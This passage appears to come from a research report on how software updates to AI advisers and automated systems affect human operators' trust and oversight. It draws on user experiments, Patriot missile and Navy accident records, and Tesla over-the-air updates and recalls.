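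The comparison with an unchanged AI also makes not updating look better than it is. The old version stayed equally reliable throughout the game, but in practice a model can get worse without being modified because the cases change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a hospital that replaces its record software. The patient data then reach the diagnostic model in a different format, and it starts to misread them. The doctor's knowledge of the model's weak spots goes out of date, as it would after an incompatible update, but she has no release date to alert her to the change.

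Hatherley accepts that teams recover once users have relearned the system, but worries about the cases they handle before then. A doctor who waits weeks to learn whether a prediction was right could take far longer to recover than the workers in the game.

### Can people tell that the model has changed?

A user can start relearning sooner if she notices the update. Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice an unannounced one. They had 252 people, recruited online, look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant decided which of them, if any, showed the same person. Each participant made eight searches, and each search used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its 2021 successor, chosen at random. From the second search onwards, participants judged whether the model was the same as in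 the previous search.

In Mohanty and colleagues' study, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They tended to answer "different" either way, reporting a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not. On these figures, participants could spot neither change nor continuity, although Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at spotting change.

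The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one 20, and participants saw the counts for both searches side by side. A larger difference in the counts did not make them more likely to say that the model had changed, and neither did the difference in waiting time, even though the researchers had added a 12-second delay for some participants. Participants judged by how accurate the results had seemed. But nearly every search was for a different face, so a poor list could mean a worse model or just a difficult portrait. Operators have the same problem whenever their cases vary from day to day.

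The test was easier than real work because participants knew that the model might change and had to think about it after every search. But it was also harder, because they had only a few minutes with models that could switch back and forth, whereas an operator may have used one version for a year. Participants' guesses did not improve over the session. The result applies most directly to newcomers, and an experienced user might well do better.

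#### A benefit the summary left out

On its own, the new model found 76% of the correct matches in the researchers' benchmark, against 54% for the old one. People working with it improved less. Their recall, the share of correct matches they picked out, rose from 56.05% to 62.64%. Their precision, the share of their chosen matches that were correct, stayed at about 81%. In searches with no correct match on the list, false matches were about as common with either model (25.4% and 27.5%).

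The rise in recall is statistically significant (p = 0.0028) and would remain so after a correction for testing three measures. This contradicts the paper's summary of the experiment, which reports "no measurable improvement in performance". The paper describes the gain as marginal elsewhere, which is fairer.

Even that may understate the gain, because recall here counts only the correct matches that the model listed, and a person cannot find a face that the search never returned. Recall for the whole process is roughly the share of correct matches that the model listed multiplied by the share of those that the person found. That comes to about 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new. This estimate assumes that the benchmark holds for the searches people actually made, but it suggests that users can benefit considerably from an update they never notice.

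They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model and scrolled past about 12 fewer faces, without knowing why. They rated its accuracy at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old model.

The apparent conflict with the assembly-line result comes from a difference between the tasks. People comparing two portraits can judge the evidence directly, so a better list helps them immediately. The workers in the game could not inspect the object, so they had to decide from experience whether to believe the AI, and the update made that experience a less reliable guide. Silent updates should therefore do the most harm where operators cannot easily check the answer.

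#### Ten users who knew

Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. The site had added the new model alongside the old one, with a button to switch between them, and told users only that the added model was new. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

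Users who saw the label "new" still misunderstood what had changed. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. One believed the new model could read names written on the photographs. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time. With only ten participants, the study cannot show how common such beliefs are, but even experienced users with both versions in front of them disagreed about basic differences between the two.

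The button did let users catch individual failures. One user saw that the new model did not return a face the old model had ranked second, which is the kind of new error the compatibility score counts. If the site had replaced the old model, the user could not have known the face was missing.

An operator who notices that an updated system contradicts its earlier advice still has to decide which version to believe. Hatherley imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets a different diagnosis from the system for each. The later diagnosis may be the wrong one, since retraining on more data sometimes lowers accuracy, overall or for particular groups. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed the system's reasoning or behaviour. If two hospitals each retrain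 the same product on their own patients' data, their versions can contradict each other in the same way on a single day.

### Explaining the change, or showing it

Many AI advisers give reasons with their advice, and a change in those reasons might make users more cautious. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) varied the reasons independently of the advice. Participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous, with help from an AI that gave a verdict and highlighted the two features that counted most toward it. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. All participants then received the same verdicts, but in one group the reasons stayed as the old version would have given them, in another about half the highlighted features changed, and in a third nearly all did.

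People noticed the new reasons, at least on average, but followed the AI's advice just as often as before. Stated trust did not differ reliably between the groups either. A further experiment used loan applications, a subject on which most people have opinions. Stated trust and satisfaction rose when the new reasons fitted common sense better and fell when they fitted it worse, but the changed reasons again had no reliable effect on how often people took the advice. An organisation that monitors an update by asking staff whether they trust the system could therefore record a change in trust even though staff rely on the system as much as before.

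The mushroom experiment gives two reasons to worry about relying on users to keep up with updates. First, the researchers picked the first 15 mushrooms so that three simple rules kept recurring, yet only 98 of the 361 participants could afterwards answer all three questions about those rules. Most participants therefore had no accurate mental model for the update to disrupt. Second, among those 98, the ones who perceived more change in the reasons also tended to think that the new version was more accurate. They had no feedback on its accuracy, and the verdicts were the same in every group, so they seem to have taken the change itself as a sign of improvement.

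Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tried to correct that assumption by showing people what the new version does. Their 280 participants trained a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected the agent's moves and received an updated version, with a warning that updates can make it worse. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. A control group received only a notice and could not choose.

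Participants' choices depended heavily on which board they watched. Some saw both versions of the agent play on the board they had just corrected, while others saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update was harmful overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected were right only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing, because the agent had often improved on that board while getting worse elsewhere. In the control group, which had to take every update, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board but only 65% helped across all 18 test boards.

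Participants did not recognise which demonstration had helped them more. They rated the two about equally satisfying and thought the familiar board showed more clearly what their corrections had achieved. A developer who chose between release notes by asking users which they liked would not learn which helped them more.

To find the most revealing board, the researchers had to know how both versions scored on every candidate board. A hospital could do something similar only if it had enough past cases with known outcomes to include those where the versions differ. It would need the same cases to calculate a compatibility score, so the two remedies could share one set of test cases. Neither remedy would protect users from a new error that the test cases miss.

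Teaching users how a system works may not help them catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) did not study updates, but they had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a video that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the system better but wrote letters with more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions, perhaps because understanding the assistant made them too confident in it. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, so the finding needs to be replicated. But after an update, users have to relearn which of the model's suggestions are wrong, and they cannot tell that from a general knowledge of how it works.

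### Trust that arrives late

Trust in a machine also changes more slowly than the machine does. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and introduced faults into it. Operators' trust dropped when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually after the plant was working properly again. In Lee and Moray's statistical model, operators' trust depended on both the plant's current performance and their trust a moment earlier.

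An update changes a system in one step, so trust that adjusts gradually will not match the system's performance for a while. In the meantime, people keep checking advice that no longer needs it if the system has improved, or keep accepting advice they should check if it has deteriorated. Wang and Yin review earlier studies which found that a good first impression is important for trust to develop. They also report that people who know the subject well can adjust their trust as they watch the system perform, which is encouraging for professionals.

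Adjusting trust more quickly would not solve the problem in the worked example. The system's overall accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, so a user whose trust closely followed the average would have relied on it more, just as it began to err on eight of the cases where she trusted it. Lee and Moray's plant got better or worse as a whole, whereas an incompatible update makes an adviser better on some cases and worse on others.

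### Does change keep people alert?

One well-known experiment suggests that a changing system might even improve oversight. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to step in when it missed one. For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. For the other, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The second group caught far more of the missed faults, apparently because constant reliability had led the first group to stop checking the gauges.

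If this carried over to updates, frequent releases would have a benefit. Users who had seen their adviser change several times would expect it to change again, so they would check its advice more often than users of a system that had behaved the same way for years.

There are reasons to doubt it. The volunteers could see the gauges, so looking more often was enough to find a missed fault, but a doctor who looks again at a wrong prediction sees the same plausible prediction. In the worked example, a user suspicious enough to redo every case would score 90, no better than if she had kept her old habits, and would lose all the time the system was meant to save.

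People must also notice a change before it can make them vigilant. In the laboratory, reliability swung widely and missed faults became plainly more common. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, participants could not tell when their model had changed, and believing that it had changed made almost no difference to what they did. They scrolled through about two more faces, but compared no more of them and spent no more time searching. This experiment is the closest to a direct test of whether a suspected update makes people more careful, although its participants were online and had little at stake.

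The timing also differs. Reliability in the 1993 experiment changed every ten minutes, whereas a system that its developer updates monthly stays the same for a month at a time. That is far longer than the volunteers with the steady automation took to stop noticing its failures.

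## What does the military record show?

The volunteers in those laboratory studies experienced the changes within a session or two. Armed forces keep weapon and command systems for decades and upgrade them throughout, so their records should be useful for studying the effects of many updates. These records contain plenty of evidence that operators lacked the proficiency their systems required, but evidence that the updates were the cause is much harder to find.

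### A month without practice

By the early 2000s, US Army units were using linked computer systems to send orders, reports and map drawings across the battlefield. Goodwin (2006), in *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills*, reviewed research on how soldiers learn and forget how to use such systems. He called the software a moving target for the people who write the training, because developers kept adding, removing and moving functions, buttons and menus. A soldier could easily train on one version and find a different one in the unit. Goodwin was well placed to describe the problem, but he cites no study that measured how the changes affected soldiers' skill.

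Researchers had measured only forgetting, and only once under controlled conditions. In 1999 William Sanders trained people on a digital display for tanks and tested them again after 30 days without practice. Their proficiency at drawing and sending map overlays had dropped by 52%, and at sending text reports by 23%. A less controlled comparison, on an intelligence system, found much less forgetting. Twenty-one people averaged 90% two months after training. Two others averaged 78% after a year, but two people are too few to support any conclusion about forgetting over a year.

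Psychologists would have expected the steep drop. Without practice, pilots hardly lose the ability to steer an aircraft, but their memory of step-by-step cockpit procedures can fall to unsafe levels within weeks. Digital skills are mostly procedures of this kind, and people forget long procedures fastest. In a survey of artillery tasks, only 20% of soldiers could still do tasks with 12 or more steps after a year.

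Nobody updated the tank display during the 30 days in Sanders's study. A researcher who tested a unit just before an update and again a month later, with little practice in between, might find that scores had halved and blame the update for a decline caused by lack of practice. A comparison group on the old software would reveal the mistake only if it had practiced just as little.

Some of the loss may also have come from poor design. The display had a "send" button that did not send overlays, and the course did not teach people to correct their typing errors. Sanders offered these as possible reasons why people forgot more than the Army's forecasting method had predicted. Experts using the method answer ten questions about a task, such as how many facts it requires and whether each step gives feedback, and their answers are used to estimate the share of people who should still be able to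 do it after a given time. The method predicted 67% for overlays and 92% for reports, but the actual results were 48% and 77%. Only the difference for reports was statistically significant. Developers could answer the same ten questions before and after changing a procedure to see whether the update had made it easier to forget.

How quickly soldiers relearn is unknown. Some told researchers that an hour or two of trying things out would restore their skill, but Goodwin found no study that had tested this. If the soldiers are right, a changed menu poses little risk to a unit with notice of a deployment but considerable risk to a crew that must act at once.

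A few of the training experiments suggest that varied training may help. Electrical repairers who learned on several similar sets of test equipment remembered no more than others, but did better when they moved to a new task. Intelligence officers who worked through exercises in groups, with little instruction, matched a conventionally taught class on the final exam and beat it on an unfamiliar exercise. Neither study involved an update, but both suggest that people can learn a system in a way that still helps them after some change to it. One Army course for artillery computer operators aimed to teach this kind of adaptable skill. Scores on a knowledge test rose, but the study had no comparison group, and nobody tested the operators on a changed system.

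The Army's only controlled measurement of how fast digital skills fade came from Sanders's study of a tank display that the Army had retired by 2006.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army has used since 1984 to shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An Army Research Laboratory team examined the human factors in these incidents. It was led by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and that the operators had less than ten seconds to decide.

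The F/A-18 was lost through a longer chain of events, which Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sets out. After the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a second look. Then radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that crews should prepare. With the batteries in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. (In his 2007 account Hawley writes instead that the system misclassified the aircraft itself.)

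Hawley does not mention any new software between the two incidents. Commanders had changed the procedure, which changed the effect of an ordinary order, much as version 3.27 changed the effect of a battery reset for the British train drivers. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This is the closest case in the Patriot record to an operator being caught out by a recent change, and that change was an improvised safety measure.

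### What Hawley attributes to updates

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley groups his team's findings under two themes. The first is "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated every function they could and left the rest to the crew without asking whether people could do it. The second is "automation misuse", in which crews relied on the system more than was warranted. Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews, who did what their training and commanders had taught them.

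Much of this has nothing to do with updates. Patriot had an automatic mode from the start. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a missile-defence system built for nuclear war, and it gave crews few points at which to influence a decision. Early guidance was that crews should not use it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also chose to reduce crews' experience and training, and its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for "rote drills" where crews needed to exercise judgement.

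Hawley also describes how upgrades from 1988 onward allowed Patriot to attack ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of the engagement. Crews came to depend on the automatic mode and turned from operators into supervisors. Hawley stresses that this change was gradual, which may be why nobody redesigned the crew's job in response to any single release, although this is an inference from his account. Each addition also gave operators more to understand, but the courses changed little.

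He also describes a failure to update. Operational tests had shown before 2003 that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Later upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it did not reach the training or the crews' written procedures. In this report's terms, the crews misunderstood the error boundary, and they would have misunderstood it just as badly if the software had not changed.

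Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012) studied Patriot's history for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Their report, *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, describes hardware and software upgrades as almost continuous, while the analysis of the operator's job fell behind. But it counts only five major variants between 1984 and 2002, an average of more than four years apart. The Army had time to rewrite its courses but did not. The smaller software releases may have come too fast for training to follow, but neither Hawley nor Brooks and colleagues say how many there were.

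These accounts also come largely from one person, Hawley. He wrote all of them except the Patriot chapter by Brooks and colleagues, which relies heavily on him. He is a good witness, who had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode, but he set out to explain how the Army had got into this position and did not test one cause against another. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, independently recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises, but its full report is classified.

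#### Could crews have become experts at all?

An experiment from before the war suggests that Patriot crews can get better at routine tasks without getting better at oversight. Leonard Adelman and colleagues put 28 two-person teams through simulated battles in 1997. Teams that had worked together longer did better, but only on tasks they regularly trained for. Their experience gave them no advantage when information about an unknown aircraft conflicted, which is when supervising automation requires thought.

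Operators also spent little time in the job. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become even an entry-level expert in any complex activity. An enlisted American operator received 20 weeks of specialist training after basic training. Israel required more than 30 months of training and unit experience for its senior control officers, though that is a higher post. Hawley writes that the US Army also moved people to other jobs before they had mastered the work. Crews who change jobs that early will not become experts on any system, even one that never changes.

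### Testing the corrected software

The Army responded to the events of 2003 in part with a large software update called Post-Deployment Build 6. Hawley's team watched a unit train for the operational test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the faults that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched radar tracks, were still frequent. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new build required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

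A later test led to the same conclusion. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said in a comment printed in Armed Forces Journal in 2011 that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the training standard provided. These two findings are the best official support for the idea that a system can come to require more skill than its operators have.

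The test results do not isolate the effect of the new software, because no group of crews fought the same battles with the old build. The crews may have done poorly because the new software was harder to use, because they were badly prepared, or both. Hawley warned at the time that the unit's weak training would undermine the test. He also found that the testers treated crew performance as a side issue and preferred to ask crews for their opinions, even though operators who are new to a function often do not know what they are missing.

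Another Patriot update gave operators back control over firing. After the 2003 incidents, some units still kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing, the practice that had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Developers replaced this practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the system fires only if an operator explicitly agrees. Hawley says he was mildly surprised that design changes meant to improve oversight kept creating new training needs by changing how crews used the system. He gives no before-and-after figures for Weapon Safe, so the argument that it helped is based on its design.

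In 2017 he wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. By then the Army had added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not made the courses much longer.

### Ships with different controls

*How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Part 4*, an article from the maritime security forum CIMSEC, addresses update frequency more directly. It argues that frequent software upgrades to combat systems make it harder to keep skills current and can force a navy to retrain its people regularly. Scripted exercises can then hide the decline. This is testimony, but a navy could test it. If it is right, crews' scores after an upgrade should hold up in rehearsed exercises and fall in unrehearsed ones. The Patriot tests fit that pattern, although they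 were not designed to detect it.

The best-known Navy accident in this debate is a poor example of how frequent updates affect operators. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the captain ordered the crew to divide steering and engine control between two stations. While doing this on the ship's touch screens, the crew unintentionally transferred steering control to the other station as well, and the helmsman believed he had lost steering. A sailor then slowed the engines, but the two throttles were not linked, so only one propeller shaft slowed. The ship turned into the tanker's path.

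The board blamed insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, which it traced to poor oversight by the Navy. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different steering controls. They were unfamiliar with the version they were using because they had changed ships, and the same could have happened even if the Navy had updated neither ship for ten years. The accident is strong evidence that operators need training on the particular version they use, but it does not show how often that version can change.

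Updates that leave several versions in a fleet carry the same risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that developers keep designs consistent, especially for systems they expect to upgrade, and explain any departure to existing users.

### When the simulator is behind

Crews cannot practise a real missile attack, so they depend on simulators. Training-device concurrency is the match between the version in a simulator and the version in the field. More frequent updates can reduce it. Suppose that a simulator receives each new version four months after the field does. With an update every six months, crews practise on an outdated version for four months out of six. With an update every three months, the simulator is always at least one version behind, and it is two behind for a third of the time.

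A delay in updating simulators does most harm when the update changes the system's behaviour. A simulator that still uses last year's rules for classifying aircraft trains crews to expect different errors from those the current system makes.

Patriot's built-in trainer had faults before the system entered service. Researchers questioned 85 service members during an operational test, and Brooks and colleagues quote the results, published in 1982. The trainer marked the wrong targets, left old alerts on the screen and did not follow the current rules for firing. Crews said they could not use it to train console operators. A later review found that it had so few scenarios that trainees learned when and where each target would appear and then worked from memory.

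A classroom simulator used from 1983 to 2006 avoided part of the problem by running Patriot's own tactical software on copies of the crew's consoles. A simulator built this way needs far less reprogramming after each update. But the Army had this simulator throughout the years when, according to its board of inquiry, crews were trained to too low a standard. Even with the right software, a simulator needs difficult scenarios and an instructor who can explain what went wrong.

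In other programmes, training also lagged behind the equipment. The Army bought the Husky Mounted Detection System in a hurry, began developing training a year after the equipment reached the field, and needed three years to make that training fully effective. The armed forces also rushed mine-resistant vehicles into service and recorded some 60 mishaps between November 2007 and June 2008, more than half of them rollovers. A lack of training was mentioned in the incident narratives for 60% of the most serious cases. Driving simulators were introduced later. Because both cases involve new equipment, they are a reasonable guide to training delays after a major upgrade but a poor one to delays after a monthly patch.

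Training for the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft had a different gap. Brooks and colleagues report that training packages lagged behind the aircraft's development and that its simulators were not linked to those of other ships and aircraft. Crews could rehearse their own jobs but could not practise operating with a battle group or the wider fleet. An update that changes how an aircraft shares information would be especially hard to learn on such a simulator.

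### Officers whose software kept changing

In one set of Army experiments, the same people used software that changed repeatedly. Carl Lickteig, William Sanders and colleagues were studying command vehicles for Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked weapons. Four lieutenant colonels fought simulated battles in a mock-up vehicle over four experiments, and the researchers changed the software along the way to automate more of the work.

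Some of the changes lightened the officers' workload, but others increased it because people then expected the group to finish the mission sooner. The officers also misunderstood the rules the software used to route a reconnaissance drone, and the drone went off course and was destroyed. The researchers concluded that more automation required more training in how it worked. After more than 40 trials, the officers still asked for more practice using the systems together.

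The officers' request does not establish that people never become proficient on a changing system. It is an opinion, and the experiments had no comparison group of experienced commanders using unchanged software, who might have asked for the same thing after 40 trials. The experiments do give a reason to measure workload after an update meant to reduce it.

Hawley quotes a 2006 briefing in which the Army Test and Evaluation Command saw no sign that units could spare the time, resources or people to train adequately on their digital systems. The complaint is about the total amount to learn, not how often releases arrive.

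The table grades the main items by the support they give to the claim that repeated change prevents proficiency.

| Evidence | Kind | What changed | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's tank display | Experiment | Nothing, apart from 30 days without practice | None |
| Adelman's Patriot teams | Experiment | Difficulty of the simulated battles | None |
| Future Combat Systems officers | Experiment | Software, several times | Weak, with mixed effects and no comparison group |
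| Patriot software tests | Test report | A large update each time | Indirect, since crews fell short but may have been badly trained |
| Patriot shoot-downs | Accident inquiry | The crew's role, over some 15 years | Weak, since design and thin training also explain them |
| USS John S. McCain | Accident inquiry | The ship some sailors served on | None |
| Goodwin and CIMSEC on constant upgrades | Testimony | Software, often | Direct, but without measurements |

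The Patriot evidence better supports the narrower claim that operators fall behind when a system gains functions and their training does not change to match. This can happen even when upgrades come only every four years.

The Army once had the means to test the broader claim. Starting in late 1988, researchers from RAND, a policy institute, put nearly all of the Army's enlisted Patriot operators through the same four simulated air battles and scored the results. One step up in the Army's aptitude categories was worth at least as much as a year's experience. If the Army had repeated those battles after every software release and kept some crews on the old version for comparison, it would have had a record of how each update affected its operators' skill.

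## What do car and airliner updates show?

The US Army could order its Patriot crews to retrain after a new release, but carmakers cannot require training for drivers when they send new software to cars that people already own. In an over-the-air update, a car downloads the software wirelessly and installs it while parked, often overnight. Afterwards, it may brake at a different distance or handle junctions differently. The screen usually lists the main changes, but nobody checks that the driver has read the list, and there is no lesson or test. By contrast, a regulator decides how much training airline pilots need before they fly a changed aircraft.

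Most of the evidence on cars concerns Tesla. Its Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also handles city traffic. Drivers must supervise both systems at all times, so they act as operators.

### Drivers who start again

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded how well she kept track of the car and the traffic. In her 2017 account, she reports problems with driver training, forming a mental model and knowing which mode the car was in. Her abstract does not list updates as a separate problem. Her log could hardly have isolated the effect of updates, because she was the only driver and was gaining experience throughout.

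Later studies include more drivers but rely on the drivers' memories. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one driver describes having to "restart" trust after each software update and cautiously relearn what the system could do. Other drivers became more watchful only after the car surprised them, for instance by getting too close to the traffic ahead.

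Some drivers test updates themselves. One user of FSD Beta, the trial version, told interviewers for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) about trying each new release on the same sections of road. If the system did something really bad a few times in one place, the driver stopped using it there until the next update. Another user saw little point in using the system every day between updates because its behavior would not change.

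Testing an update on familiar roads is sensible, but it reveals only the changes that matter on those roads. In the grid experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people who judged an updated agent on the board they knew did worse than chance when the update was harmful overall. Similarly, a driver whose car handles the daily route better after an update could wrongly conclude that it also drives better on other roads.

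An update can also give drivers a good reason to trust a system more. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) describes a driver whose Tesla often moved into the wrong lane. After an update, the driver had to confirm lane changes before the car made them, and grew more confident over some smooth trips. Like Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, this update returned a decision to the operator.

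People who volunteer to test unfinished software are probably keener than most owners. But in a survey by Dikmen at the University of Waterloo, most Tesla drivers said they checked several sources of information after an update, though not the owner's manual.

A driver can check several sources and still not understand the change. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examined drivers' understanding of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) and their confidence in that understanding. People who had tried a new collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it better. Those who had tried a system that helped to control the car understood it better, but were not necessarily more confident. This may be because a collision warning seldom sounds, so a short drive teaches little about it, whereas a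 driver can watch steering assistance work throughout the drive.

Kim also studied how knowledge of a familiar system carries over to a new one. People understood the new system better where it shared features with the old one and had difficulty where the two were inconsistent, as Osgood's account of transfer would predict. But none of the dissertation's three studies varied how often a system changed.

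A carmaker could reduce how much drivers must relearn by keeping features consistent, and could teach them about the remaining changes. In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues suggest a way to decide when an update calls for teaching. They represent a system's parts and its user as a network and measure how strongly the parts are connected. This is one answer to the National Academies' problem of defining a "meaningful" change. But a large error in a single component might leave the network looking much the same.

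### When the car brakes for nothing

In October 2021 Tesla recalled a version of FSD because its emergency braking reacted to dangers that did not exist. Tesla said the software update had triggered the fault, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

Drivers also complained of "phantom braking" while using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within three seconds on an open road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating in February 2022 and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without a recall. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, in a population of 695,000 cars and identifies no collisions.

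The reports could reflect a bad change followed by two good updates, but their later decline does not establish that the updates worked. Some of the reports were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. But Tesla had been building these models without radar since May 2021, so some of the drivers who complained may never have driven a car that braked differently. Complaints also rose with publicity, including news of the investigation, and that publicity later faded.

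Mohanty and colleagues describe a more alarming incident from September 2023. After an FSD Beta update, a car on a highway swerved towards the median at high speed and the driver had to intervene. Several other drivers reported similar behaviour. Their reports do not show whether the previous version would have steered correctly in the same places.

Drivers could hardly miss any of these errors. An update that made a car stop recognising some obstacle would be harder to detect, because there would be no sign of the error until a driver met that obstacle and failed to brake. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find the new errors that matter most for oversight. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* also warns that over-the-air updates may introduce latent faults. The cars tested for that paper did worst at some apparently simple tasks, such as detecting a lane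 departure.

### The Autopilot recall

An over-the-air update can also repair a whole fleet without garage visits. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised a free software fix, including for cars built as early as October 2012.

NHTSA had linked 467 crashes to three patterns. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, in 145 the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Many drivers had time to act, since the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with suitable data, according to NHTSA's *Additional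 Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

This is strong evidence of poor oversight, but not of harm from frequent updates. NHTSA found the pattern in all Tesla models and hardware versions. It blamed a system that encouraged confidence but did little to check drivers' attention, and thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust it too much. The 467 crashes also exclude 75 that NHTSA classed separately as FSD Beta crashes, so they provide little evidence about the software that some drivers were testing release by release.

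NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | What the update changed |
|---|---|
| Confusion about which functions are on | Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, and overriding the steering then cancels cruise control too |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls |
| Drivers who disengage as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
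| Drivers who disengage later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot |
| Alerts that are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, in Models 3 and Y |

The first change addresses a danger in the original design. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA examined 55 crashes of this kind in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. With the new setting, the car slows down noticeably, so the driver can tell that something has changed.

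However, Tesla left this setting off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Two cars with identical software can therefore respond differently to the same tug on the wheel. A driver who borrows a car may have learned the other response, just as the sailors on loan to the USS John S. McCain had learned different steering controls.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Since the recall, Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring and released separate updates to reduce skidding crashes and collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA wanted to know why the recall had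 not included those updates. Each further change also makes it harder to tell which version of the remedy an evaluation covers.

Twenty crashes in roughly four and a half months is about four a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the remedy installed, and NHTSA did not yet know how far those cars had driven. It asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a much fairer comparison.

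Late reports could also distort the count. In August 2025 NHTSA began looking into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). That inquiry was still open in April 2026, as was an October 2025 inquiry into FSD manoeuvres that break traffic laws.

### How pilots qualify on a changed aircraft

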